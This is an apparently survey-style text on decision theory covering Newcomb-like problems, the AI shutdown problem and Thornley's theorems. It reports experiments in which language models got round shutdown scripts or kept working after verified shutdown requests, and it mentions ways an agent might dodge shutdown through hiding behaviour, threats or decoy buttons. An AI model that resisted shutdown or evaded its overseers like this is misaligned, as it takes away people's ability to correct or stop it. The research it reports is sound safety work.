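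A buyer who is equally torn between the two boxes is in a state of stable indecision. But if he must end up with one of them and the seller can foresee which, he still loses money. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will choose at random. If being undecided counts as choosing at random, even indecision is unstable, because the buyer would then expect empty boxes and prefer to walk away. Schwarz grants that some problems have no ratifiable act and no stable indecision, and he is not sure what to say about them. In another post he cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper and one by Gallow from the same year as suggesting that CDT gives problematic advice about sequences of choices.

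A causal decision theorist could also accept the Monday payment and point out that rational people often change their minds. Before the predictor looks, CDT favors committing to one box, and afterward it favors taking both. Followers of EDT make a similar change in the transparent version once they see the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent changes her mind in those cases because she loses her influence over the box or sees what is in it. Neither happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new before he buys.

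He could instead follow the policy he would have committed to before his first choice. That avoids the sure loss on Monday, but he still buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. This approach also gives odd results in other cases. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On this view she should take one box, because her first choice came before the scan. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first choice would come after the scan and she should take both boxes.

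A more promising repair lets the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 under another, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better under every set, so he still takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, and they seem right about the standard version, which uses a single set of probabilities. But two-boxing can still be defended with the modified version. The case also gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT, since followers of either theory keep their dollar.

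### Machines that people can switch off

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build a "corrigible" agent. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Building such an agent is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever the goal is, if it keeps running.

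In *The shutdown problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley (2024) turned part of this into a puzzle for decision theorists. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls such work "constructive decision theory", a third branch alongside the study of how people choose and the study of how rational agents choose. It is close to the project Kumar and Kokotajlo recommended to philosophers in 2017.

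Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than the expected utility maximizers in the 2015 results. According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what will happen if the button is pressed will try to cause the press. For example, if people will press the button with a probability of 50 percent when the agent leaves it alone and 10 percent when the agent interferes, an agent that prefers to keep running will interfere, because that raises its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 percent. The proof needs six conditions, including transitive preferences and the ability to think one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering and has no objection to interfering in itself.

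The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such preferences. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a motive to interfere with the button.

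The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will accept a loss to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down right away and running for one more step without discovering anything. It will then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown at the second step and lets it discover the 101. Making the agent less patient reduces how much it will give up, but also makes it less useful.

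Thornley uses the theorems' conditions as a checklist, since an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of them. The natural one to violate is the condition that the agent does not mind interfering. Developers could punish the agent in training whenever it blocks the button. But it might also prevent a shutdown by hiding its behavior, making threats or building a decoy button, and developers could not tell whether it had learned to avoid interfering in general or only to avoid the tricks they had punished.

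Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) therefore drops the completeness requirement and proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four in a short run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it will maximize expected utility while ignoring the probability of each run length. It works as well as it can for however long it has, and sacrifices nothing to get more time.

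The agent does what is best for each possible length of run and ignores how its acts affect the length. It resembles a student who thinks he has no reason to study because he will either pass or fail. Thorstad similarly compares it to a man who pays no tax because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. Such reasoning conflicts with CDT, EDT and FDT. Thornley can accept that because he is looking for a procedure that makes a machine safe, and he doesn't have to claim that the machine's choices are rational.

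It can still be expensive. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), by Cullen, Garland and colleagues, the researchers train agents in a small grid where they collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. According to Thorstad, they measure two things:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins the agent expects to collect in a game of length l ÷ the most it could expect)

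P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to a game of length l. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still collect much less than it could. Suppose that a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that always lengthens the game collects 100 coins. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet both have perfect Usefulness. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that anyone has shown it is justified. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

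He also objects that Thornley's theorems do not show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running unless people ask it to stop. The request is evidence that something will go wrong if the agent continues, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not want to ignore it.

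This is consistent with the theorems, because an agent that minds disobeying violates one of Thornley's conditions, and an agent that learns from the request that stopping is better will then prefer to be shut down. Thorstad and Thornley disagree about which kind of agent developers are likely to get. Thorstad thinks a model can learn from familiar cases to obey such requests in new ones, while Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm it had learned this.

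An agent might also leave its own shutdown button alone but build other agents that resist shutdown. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion with the philosopher Sami Petersen, makes this part of the problem by requiring the agent to shut down its tools and offspring as well as itself. One reply is that the easiest way for an agent to make new agents is to copy itself, and exact copies would also have no preference about how long a run lasts. To make different ones, it would have to train them, and people could watch for that.

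Experiments on language models have so far mainly tested whether they stop when told to. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply.

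Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on more realistic work. Thornley is one of the authors. They inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and let the model check a digital signature to see whether each request was genuine. They ran 63,000 such tests. In separate runs they removed the signature check, and in others they planted requests in files that the model was reading, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2, were:

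| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

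Much apparent resistance is doubt about who is making the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify and none of those it could. But some models continued even after verifying a request. In conversations taken from real software development, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3 verified one request and still asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

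Given Thornley's theorems, one would expect this from an agent that wants to complete its task, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. The low rates in the first column give some support to Thorstad's expectation that models will honor clear requests. But Biyani and colleagues tested how models respond to a request, while the theorems are about agents that interfere with a shutdown button in advance. Schlatter and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation in the theorems, because the models knew about the shutdown script before it ran and some got around it.

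### Which decision theory language models favor

In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues studied how existing language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. They expected AI agents to interact increasingly with agents that reason the same way, which makes the twin prisoner's dilemma a practical problem.

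Some of the questions test ability and have answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Others test attitudes on matters where decision theorists disagree, such as whether to take one box. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can therefore agree about how well a model understands decision theory without agreeing about what it should choose.

Researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other companies. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that scored higher on ability also tended to favor EDT. The pattern is reversed among philosophers, where specialists in decision theory take two boxes more often than non-specialists. Neither pattern shows who is right. The models learned from human writing and from their developers' training,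 and much newer models have since replaced all of them.

A more recent result shows that training can move a model in the opposite direction. As the title of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* indicates, a model in the Kimi series came to favor CDT more after reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns rewards. One possible explanation is that this kind of training compares acts in much the way CDT does. Suppose that two copies of a model each cooperate with probability p, and that their random choices are independent. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the average rewards are:

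Cooperating: p × $1,000,000

Defecting: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting earns $1,000 more whatever p is, so training strengthens it until both copies defect and each receives $1,000. A causal decision theorist does the same calculation in Newcomb's problem, using the probability that the box is full instead of p. If the developers rewarded each copy for their combined winnings, cooperating would earn more whatever the other copy did, and the same method would teach the model to cooperate. This would be Schwarz's remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent follows CDT and cares what happens to its twin.
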